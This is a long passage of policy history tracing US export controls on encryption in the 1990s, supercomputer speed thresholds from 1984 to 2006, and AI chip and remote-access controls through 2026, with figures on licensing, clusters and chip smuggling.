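The United States then tried to get other governments to maintain limits on encryption exports. CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War, had been replaced by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group of 33 countries that agree on a common control list but issue their own licences. Wassenaar rules had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 the members agreed to remove controls on all products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but to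 start controlling mass-market software with longer keys.

It did not hold for long. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States and Britain used to intercept satellite and other communications. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies. Governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted to protect their communications from the NSA, and in June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end encryption controls among its members and close partners.

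By September 1999, 258 members of the House of Representatives, well over half, had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. On 16 September, before the bill reached a vote, the Clinton administration announced that it would change the rules itself. It published the new regulations on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any key length to any non-government customer, except in seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. They could also export retail products to governments. People who published open-source code, which anyone may read and copy, only had to notify the Commerce Department.

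Officials were unsure how to describe the new policy. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno announced that it "substantially relaxes export controls", but answered "No" when a reporter asked if it was a relaxation. She accepted that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, maintained that his department had written the first draft and that the policy was simply a different approach.

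Hamre had a point, because the government had largely stopped trying to delay strong encryption but kept the rules that let it see where much of it was going. It would still review each new product before export, and companies had to report where many of the stronger ones went. Hamre explained that the agencies needed this information to develop their own tools. The government also still required licences for sales of more specialised products to foreign governments, and did not count equipment for large communications networks as retail. Diffie and Landau note that national communication systems are the main target of American interception.

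Licensing continued on a smaller scale. The Bureau of Export Administration handled 1,094 applications in the year to September 2000, 37 per cent fewer than the year before. It approved 842, returned 243 without a decision and refused nine. In October 2000, after the European announcement, the bureau let companies export most products to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had notified it.

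### Counting the foreign competition

Critics of the controls often cited a survey published three months before the September announcement. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain led with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers that supported longer keys than DES.

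The researchers updated a database that some of them had been compiling since 1993. They posted requests for information to Internet newsgroups and mailing lists, looked through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, which supplied most of the new entries. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

This method was effective at finding products but did little to test them. When the Council examined the same database in 1996, the compilers had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the listed products. Council members read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious mistakes. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one let users set a minimum key length of zero. The Council added that American products were not necessarily better.

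A count of products also does not show how many people used them. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor or a browser, with encryption built in. The foreign products were mostly separate security programs, which fewer people use because they are less convenient. But a government or company that badly wanted strong encryption needed only one good product, and at least one of the 167 was very likely good.

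There was also some evidence that American companies were losing business. Hoffman and colleagues quote a group of government advisers on Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European market for Internet banking software and had moved into other kinds of electronic commerce. Some foreign companies also advertised that American encryption might be weak and would involve a lot of red tape.

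### Why the controls gave way

Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999) explained the government's decision in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, a report released with the September announcement. They cited the needs of electronic commerce, better foreign products and new ways of distributing software. They also reported that 2.1 million Pentagon computers connected to networks on an average working day, and that 95 per cent of the Pentagon's communications went over public circuits or used commercial software and hardware. The Pentagon therefore needed American companies to put strong encryption in their ordinary products, but companies that made half or more of their sales abroad had little reason to do so while they could not export the result.

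The House bill probably affected the timing, but it can't be the whole explanation. McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, pointed out that opponents in the Senate could have blocked the bill and that Clinton had threatened to veto it. He also mentioned that Vice President Gore's presidential campaign needed support in Silicon Valley, but thought technology executives cared more about other issues.

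The most basic weakness of the controls was that encryption needs no scarce input and is easy to copy. This alone did not end them. It was already true when PGP went abroad in 1991, and the limits on mass-market products lasted more than eight years after that, because a few American companies made most of the software people used. Unlike an anonymous programmer, Netscape and Microsoft could not ignore the Commerce Department. The concentration of the industry gave the government some of the leverage that the scarcity of fissile material provides in nuclear controls, though less reliably, because new suppliers could enter the business without building a factory. Open-source software weakened that leverage further, since programmers around the world could add encryption to a program that had left the United States without it.

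Foreign availability was not enough to reverse the policy either. The survey had already found about 450 foreign products by the mid-1990s, and Clinton responded by freeing officials from the duty to consider them. Foreign products did weaken the case for the controls, because customers who could not buy American encryption could buy it elsewhere.

The courts might have ended the controls on source code, but the ruling for Bernstein lasted less than five months, and the government could have met many of the judges' objections by adding deadlines and a right of appeal. Diffie and Landau think officials feared the Supreme Court would go further, which would have given them another reason to settle.

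Commercial demand comes closest to explaining the reversal on its own, and it also fits the timing best. Before the Internet, the controls cost American companies little because they had few foreign customers for encryption. By 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, predicted that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That range is so wide that the estimate is little better than a guess, but nobody doubted that the market was growing quickly.

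Even so, demand alone might only have produced more exemptions like those the government had already made for banks, insurers and online merchants. That approach could have continued if encryption were like a reactor, which stays where the buyer puts it, but mass-market software spreads beyond the customers who are allowed to have it. In August 1999, a panel of presidential advisers warned that such products were hard to control once companies could export them even to limited sectors. Demand and easy copying together would probably have ended the controls without the courts, though perhaps a few years later. If copying had been easy but demand low, the controls would have stayed roughly as they were in the 1980s, with many gaps but easy enough to keep.

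### The delay, and what it cost

The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. The Council found in 1996 that they had a "nontrivial impact" on the technology's use around the world. Foreign companies had not filled the gap left by the missing American products.

Netscape's browser gives a rough idea of the delay. By early 1996 an American could buy a boxed copy with 128-bit keys, but the version that anyone could download had to use the weak encryption that the export rules allowed. Most foreign customers could not freely get the strong version from Netscape until January 2000, about four years later. The government had made earlier exceptions for banks and certain other businesses, and some customers could buy a foreign program instead of waiting.

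The delay affected Americans too. Most of them downloaded the weak version of Netscape because it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system everywhere with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace this with stronger encryption, but the Council expected that many would not. Another company told the Council that it had removed all encryption from a product to avoid the rules. Making two versions of a program costs more than making one, so companies often applied the export limit at home as well. Diffie and Landau believe that this was one of the limit's purposes.

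Some of the weak encryption outlasted the rules by fifteen years. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher and keys. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone between the browser and the website tampers with this negotiation so that the two settle on an old export-grade key. This was a 512-bit public key, the longest that the 1992 rules had allowed in mass-market software. (Public keys have to be longer than the keys in the table above because an attacker can work them out by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every possibility.) By 2015 the factoring took hours, after which the attacker could read passwords and other private data.

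Kehl and colleagues report that the FREAK flaw affected Android and Apple devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. In May 2015 researchers described a similar attack, Logjam, which also forced connections down to export-grade keys. The deliberately weak option existed only because of the export rules, but engineers share the blame because they left it in their software long after anyone needed it. FREAK also relied on a browser bug.

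Encryption has never entirely left the export control lists. American rules in the 2020s still cover most products with keys longer than 56 bits, but an exception lets companies sell nearly all of them abroad without a licence. A 2021 amendment ended the notification requirement for open-source code that uses standard ciphers and reduced reporting on mass-market products. Companies must still submit some products for review before export, including certain network equipment and products with unpublished ciphers. They also need a licence for embargoed countries and for some sales to foreign governments, particularly of code-breaking tools.

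## Supercomputer export thresholds, 1984 to 2006

While the United States was trying to hold back encryption, it also limited exports of fast computers, which is the closest precedent for restricting the hardware that trains AI models. Computers can't be copied the way encryption software was. A supercomputer of the 1980s cost millions of dollars and came from one of a few companies, so a government could count, license and inspect it. But the speed thresholds for these controls still rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, and by the end officials doubted that the controls achieved much.

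### An agreement between two suppliers

Until the mid-1980s, the members of CoCom controlled the sale of nearly every computer to communist countries. They met in Paris, kept a common list and could block one another's exports. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, judge that the controls on the largest computers worked "beyond reasonable expectations". They know of few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained one of these machines and put it to use.

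Other sources rate CoCom as less effective. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that it did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* mentions that VAX computers diverted in 1983 helped Soviet missile and aircraft designers. Both views can be right, because the VAX was a mid-sized commercial machine, much more common than a supercomputer. The Soviet Union did lag in supercomputers. Its most powerful production computer of the mid-1980s, the Elbrus-2, could do 94 million calculations a second, while the American Cray-1, from the previous decade, had a theoretical peak of 160 million.

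In the early 1980s Japanese companies began building supercomputers, so the United States could no longer control the supply alone. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports, including sales to countries outside the communist bloc, which CoCom did not cover. For seven years they used an unpublished list of the ten or so fastest machines. A buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded what the computer did, or limits on who could use it.

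India installed an American Cray at its weather bureau in 1986, under conditions that kept most Indian scientists away from it. Partly out of frustration with these restrictions, Indian engineers built their own machine, the Param, without asking for any other country's permission. It linked as many as 64 processors that anyone could buy. They introduced it in 1992 and sold some abroad, including to Canada and Germany, though it was much less powerful than the best American computers.

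American manufacturers complained that the secret list made decisions look arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced it with a published limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. An exporter could calculate a computer's rating from its hardware, without running a program on it. This made the rule easy to apply, but the rating was only a rough guide to what the computer could do.

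The limit soon covered machines that were not generally considered supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, now exceeded it. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept only 1,500, and that limit took effect in 1994.

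### Four tiers and a rising limit

CoCom dissolved the same year, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. In January 1996 the United States introduced its own system, which sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, needed no licences.
- Tier 2, including South America, South Africa and much of South-East Asia, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
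- Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.
- Tier 4, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the main limit changed:

| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Who needed a licence above it |
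|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | nearly all foreign buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | nearly all foreign buyers |
| 1996 | 7,000 | civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | all buyers in tier 3 |

The last limit is 974 times the first, so the limit doubled about once a year for ten years. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the early limits applied to almost everyone and the later ones only to the riskier countries. If anything, this makes the loosening look smaller than it was. The limit for a French company went from 195 to none, and the limit for a military buyer in China rose 95-fold in six years, from 2,000 to 190,000.

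The limit rose mostly because ordinary computers improved so quickly. In 2004 most new desktop computers had ratings of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 31 to 62 times the 1992 limit. Without the increases, an American shop would have needed a licence to send a home computer to almost any other country.

In the 1980s, supercomputers used specially designed processors that only a few companies could make. By 1995, most supercomputer manufacturers were combining the same microprocessors used in workstations, because a new microprocessor cost billions of dollars to design and produce, and only mass-market sales could recover that cost. The parts of a controlled computer were therefore on sale nearly everywhere.

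### The Stanford test

The 1996 limits drew heavily on the Stanford study. In it, Goodman and colleagues argued that export controls on computers make sense only if three assumptions hold: some important military tasks need very fast computers, some hostile countries can perform those tasks, and the computers have features that make them controllable.

The first and third assumptions set bounds on the limit. The lower bound, *L*, is the performance of the best computer that a restricted country can obtain anyway, by building it or by buying it through channels that nobody can police. The upper bound, *U*, is the lowest performance that an important military task still beyond that country's reach requires. A useful limit *T* has to lie between them:

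*L < T < U*

A government that sets the limit below *L* burdens its own exporters without denying the other country anything, while one that sets it above *U* gives away a military capability it could have withheld.

To estimate *L*, the researchers considered what makes a computer hard to track: its size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether it was sold through dealers, and how easily a customer could upgrade it. Upgrading was a particular worry because a buyer could order a small version that needed no licence and later add processors without the manufacturer knowing. The researchers assumed that a popular machine became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when used ones began to change hands.

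This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The researchers expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. For the upper bound, they interviewed people who ran American military programs and asked them to name the least powerful computer that would do the job. One group of research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of operational tasks, including detailed weather forecasts and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000.

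The two bounds tend to converge, because *L* rises as chips get faster, while the computing power needed for a given task falls as programmers find better algorithms. A rise from 4,200 to 16,000 MTOPS in four and a half years is growth of about 35 per cent a year. Starting from 4,200 and growing at that rate, *L* would pass the requirement of a 10,000-MTOPS task in a little under three years, or in just over two if better algorithms also cut that requirement by 10 per cent a year. The study gave no figure for the effect of better algorithms, which would also force a compute cap to fall.

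Once *L* exceeds the computing power a task requires, export controls can no longer keep that task out of reach. The government can raise the limit to protect more demanding tasks, but if no important tasks remain above *L*, no limit passes the test. The researchers thought this unlikely to happen soon, because faster computers also make new military uses possible. A narrower gap between *L* and the world's best machines would be another sign of trouble. The researchers expected the gap to narrow if manufacturers stopped building special machines and relied on parts that customers could assemble themselves.

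By 1995 *L* already exceeded the computing power needed for basic nuclear weapon design and codebreaking, the tasks that had first justified the controls, so nobody could withhold the computers needed for them. As McLoughlin and Fergusson point out, scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Later warheads require more computing power, and a country that cannot test them needs good simulations. But simulations depend on data from past tests, which governments guard closely. An Energy Department study in 1998 concluded that faster computers would help China's programme most if all nuclear tests were banned. It also concluded that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on a personal computer.

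A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, found that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. The researchers found many military uses for fast computers but had trouble finding ones that were extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that export controls could severely hold back.

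### Were the computers really uncontrollable?

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Stanford study in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). It found that the researchers had offered no hard evidence that computers of 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They had argued that tracking the machines would cost too much but had not estimated the cost. They also put the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study took only about three months, and the researchers had themselves asked for better data.

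GAO also found little foreign competition. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and Japan and Germany had controls much like the American ones. Two of the three Japanese companies that competed globally said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. American officials believed that China's and India's own machines reached only 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS, although China claimed 13,000 for its newest. One official said that Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. Foreign availability was therefore a weaker argument against controls on supercomputers than it had been against controls on encryption.

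The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was the wrong test because open markets let computers pass from one country to another regardless of who made them. This was a fair point about small machines that dealers sold by the thousand, but it was less persuasive for large ones. The department had no research to offer beyond the Stanford study.

The government did not follow the study consistently either. It set the limit for military buyers in tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS, far below the level the study called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they chose that figure.

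The later increases had a different weakness. In *Challenges and Changes for Controls on Computer Exports* (2000), GAO told the Senate that officials were raising the limits based on what manufacturers expected to mass-produce next, before there were any sales data. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The government raised the limit to 28,000 because the industry expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The increase to 190,000 in January 2002 was reportedly made for a similar reason, since that was the rating of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

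The Stanford researchers had assumed that a machine would take two years to become uncontrollable, though they conceded that one might be enough for some models. By their reasoning, the government could probably have controlled these computers for a while longer. It gave up control earlier because manufacturers wanted to sell their new models in China and Russia as soon as they were ready. The sums at stake were modest, as China bought only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2004.

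To make officials justify each increase, Congress passed a law in November 1997 requiring the president to report on all the military uses of computers below a proposed new limit and what those uses would mean for national security. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 uses, although a government-sponsored study had listed 172 at or below 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase opened to civilian buyers. GAO's *National Security Risks and Revisions to Controls on Computers* adds that nobody could check the case for the 1999 increase because officials had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

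### Clusters

A determined buyer could get more computing power than even these generous limits allowed by building a cluster, a group of ordinary computers that work on a problem together over a network. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (December 2000) reported that people had used parts anyone could buy to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit then in force. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

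Building a cluster did not require much money or rare skill. According to a Livermore laboratory analysis, linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The software was available on the Internet, some of it free, and universities around the world taught students to program such systems. Officials at Los Alamos said that engineers in China and India already had the expertise.

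The Stanford study had discussed clusters in 1995 but left them out of its lower bound, because the networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on work that divides into separate pieces, such as analysing thousands of images, but badly on problems like weather forecasting, in which each processor constantly depends on results from the others. The networks improved quickly after that, and Livermore thought building a useful cluster had become far easier in three years.

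The figure of 70,000 still overstates what a cluster could do. GAO itself warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers in the cluster, because this ignores the time they spend exchanging data. According to Livermore, clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading supercomputers of a similar design. Some tasks could not be divided among computers, and some battlefield tasks required answers faster than a cluster could provide them.

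Clusters were also harder to operate than to build. A large computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between processors, disks and archives. American laboratories paid the manufacturer for software that did this, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of it by hand. GAO noted that this might matter less in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. Relying on clusters therefore probably took extra time and effort but ruled out only the few tasks that needed a single machine.

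GAO collected a dozen ideas for repairing the system. Officials could restrict networking equipment instead of computers, but factories around the world already made it, and only the most advanced products still depended on their manufacturers. They could tie the limit to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so it would rise automatically. This would have avoided repeated arguments over the number, but it would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster. A Defense Department official suggested concentrating on traditional supercomputers with specialised processors. The world bought only about 300 of these a year, so officials could still keep count of them.

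Supporters of MTOPS thought that an imperfect measure was better than none. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* criticizes the measure because buyers could combine uncontrolled chips and officials had to keep updating the limit. AI developers also combine large numbers of chips, and some may be able to spread training across separate sites.

### Diversions and inspections

Some buyers broke the rules. Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb, obtained American computers after the United States had refused to license sales for nuclear work in Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 IBM machines at the laboratory, and GAO counts 17 computers. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and paid the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The United States wanted the computers back, but after two years of talks it settled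 for a Russian promise to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

American officials found a Sun Microsystems computer at a military research institute in Changsha, China. A distributor in Hong Kong had reportedly sold it in 1997 without a licence, and it went back to the United States that November.

The 1996 system made such cases more likely, because it left sellers to decide whether a customer in tier 3 was civilian or military. This is hard to judge in China, where many state-owned companies have close ties to the armed forces. The US government approved 395 computer export licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sent 77 high-performance computers to China without an individual licence.

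Congress reacted with the 1997 law, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required officials to visit every such computer after delivery. China had never allowed these visits. It agreed to them in June 1998, but the Commerce Department thought it futile to ask about machines delivered before then.

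A visit could confirm that a computer was where it should be, which made moving it secretly riskier, but it revealed little about how the computer was used. An inspector who finds plutonium in its sealed can knows it is not in a bomb, whereas a university computer could run both weather models and missile simulations without being moved. Checking its use would have required experts to examine its internal records, which GAO thought possible but costly and intrusive. The visiting officials had no training for that.

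By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 visits to check exported computers. Michael Garcia, the department's head of enforcement, told Congress that some of these visits were for computers no longer advanced enough to need controls. The 1997 law had set the threshold for visits at 2,000 MTOPS, and Congress did not let it rise with the notification level until October 1999. Garcia also testified that China had refused access to some advanced computers with potential military uses.

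### The end of MTOPS

In January 2001, days before leaving office, President Clinton supported ending export controls on high-performance computers because he saw no meaningful standard on which to base them. The 1997 law prevented him from ending them himself, so he raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS and recommended that his successor ask Congress to repeal the law's requirements. The House of Representatives rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

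By then even supporters of the controls were unhappy with MTOPS. GAO and two expert panels had recommended dropping the measure, which depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast a computer could move data. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to replace it with a measure of how many trillion high-precision calculations a computer can do per second, and the United States adopted the new measure in 2006. It suited modern chips better, but officials still had to choose a limit and keep raising it.

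## Export controls on AI chips and trained models since 2022

The measure adopted in 2006 is still part of the American rules for whole computers, but since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has also restricted single chips. The older measure adds up the performance of many processors, while the new one rates each chip by itself (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Buyers therefore can't avoid the limit by building a cluster, because every fast chip in it already needs a licence.

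American aims had also changed. One of the comments quoted Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had rejected the old "sliding scale approach" of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States now wanted "as large a lead as possible". A fixed limit would produce such a lead as American chips got faster, whereas the supercomputer limits had risen with the market for ten years.

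### What the rules measure

The October 2022 rule multiplied the number of operations a chip could do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The October 2023 rule kept this idea, defined it more carefully and renamed it total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

A chip can usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length gives roughly the same score for both. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models when officials wrote the first rule, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800.

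At first a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for China that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but kept most or all of the originals' speed at AI arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. In October 2023 officials dropped the data-exchange condition, so the H800 needed a licence, as the H100 already did.

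The 2023 rule also added a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could have linked several small chips that each scored just under 4,800. The rule restricts a chip that scores only 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the next threshold of 2,400. The chip was slow at training, but it had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. TPP, like the earlier MTOPS metric, does not measure memory speed.

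The 2023 rule also extended the controls to dozens of countries besides China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. For China and other countries under an American arms embargo, officials reviewed applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally refuse.

One commenter told the bureau that China could probably develop the chips it needed anyway, "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". The bureau did not directly dispute this, but replied that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help design them, depend on advanced chips. If the commenter was right, the controls would delay China and raise its costs but would not prevent it from getting the chips.

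### A supply chain with few suppliers

China can pay for almost any factory it wants, so the controls depend on steps in chipmaking that it cannot quickly reproduce with money alone. The bureau targeted what it called "key gateway items", which Chinese companies need but do not make themselves.

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use this light. The machines make it by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, and they steer it with mirrors because glass would absorb it. ASML sells a few dozen of these machines a year, and the Dutch government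 has never let it ship one to China.

Memory is another chokepoint. A fast processor sits idle most of the time if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all of it. The United States added controls on this memory in December 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

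Most of these companies are not American. The United States applies its controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, which lets it require licences for goods made abroad with American technology or software. All advanced chip factories use both. The United States also needed allied governments to cooperate, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands announced their own limits on chipmaking equipment.

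This leverage rests on skill and a network of suppliers built up over time, so it could erode, unlike the physics of a nuclear bomb. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. Centrifuge know-how had reached Pakistan in a similar way. Chinese factories meanwhile use older deep ultraviolet machines to print a single layer in several passes, which works but is slow and spoils more chips.

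The controls also give Chinese suppliers customers they would not otherwise have had. One commenter told the bureau in 2023 that the first rule had already significantly boosted Chinese makers of chip materials, and the bureau accepted that Chinese companies might fill the gaps.

### From refusal to conditional sales

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted every country into a tier for chip licences, much as the 1996 rules did for supercomputers, and it added the first controls on model weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

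The new administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Officials would now consider applications case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with a score of about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, does not.

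The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the deal must test a sample from every shipment. The buyer has to screen its own customers, including anyone who would use the chips over the Internet from a listed country.

Shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what American customers have received. A company that had shipped a million H200s in the United States could send up to 500,000 to China, which would provide more computing power than most estimates of what has been smuggled. The bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year, but one application can cover many chips.

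A score of 21,000 is 4.4 times the 2022 limit, though the two figures are not equivalent because the H200 still needs a licence, which officials can refuse. Sullivan's policy had been to keep the limit fixed. Little more than three years later, officials were prepared to approve chips that his policy would have ruled out, which looks much like the way the supercomputer thresholds moved.

Other changes in 2026 tightened the rules. According to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, guidance issued on 31 May confirmed that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips anywhere in the world, resolving a doubt left by the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

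A Chinese company could still train a model on chips rented in another country, without moving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in November to bring remote use into line with the limits on physical shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have come to about 32 million, so the limit allows ordinary business computing but not training on that scale. Data centres networked into one system count together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among sites.

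The rule took effect on 19 November. It gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American buyers. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year. Two of these are the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, from China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would ban sales to China of ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines. China's most advanced chip factories rely on those machines.

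### How many chips reached China anyway

Nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that the figure for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because its researchers had to extrapolate from known cases. Prosecutions give a firmer but much lower figure. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or a little over 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each.

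Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had long played down the smuggling of the company's advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

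The senators mostly wanted to know how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting them to China. They asked repeatedly but did not get a number, and McGuire found the answers evasive. He also notes that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Huang (2026) told the committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that as far as he knew Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

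If the suspicions about Megaspeed prove right, the think tank's median estimate may be too low, since a few billion dollars buys roughly 100,000 chips. A nuclear inspector in the same position would have an initial inventory to compare with a later count. The American government has no such inventory because it licensed chips but never kept a record of where they all were.

China also makes AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make no more than 200,000 that year. On paper, Huawei's 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so 200,000 would equal about 160,000 H100s. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, though a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could easily have kept it from doing so. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and its newest are each more than twice as fast as an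 H100.

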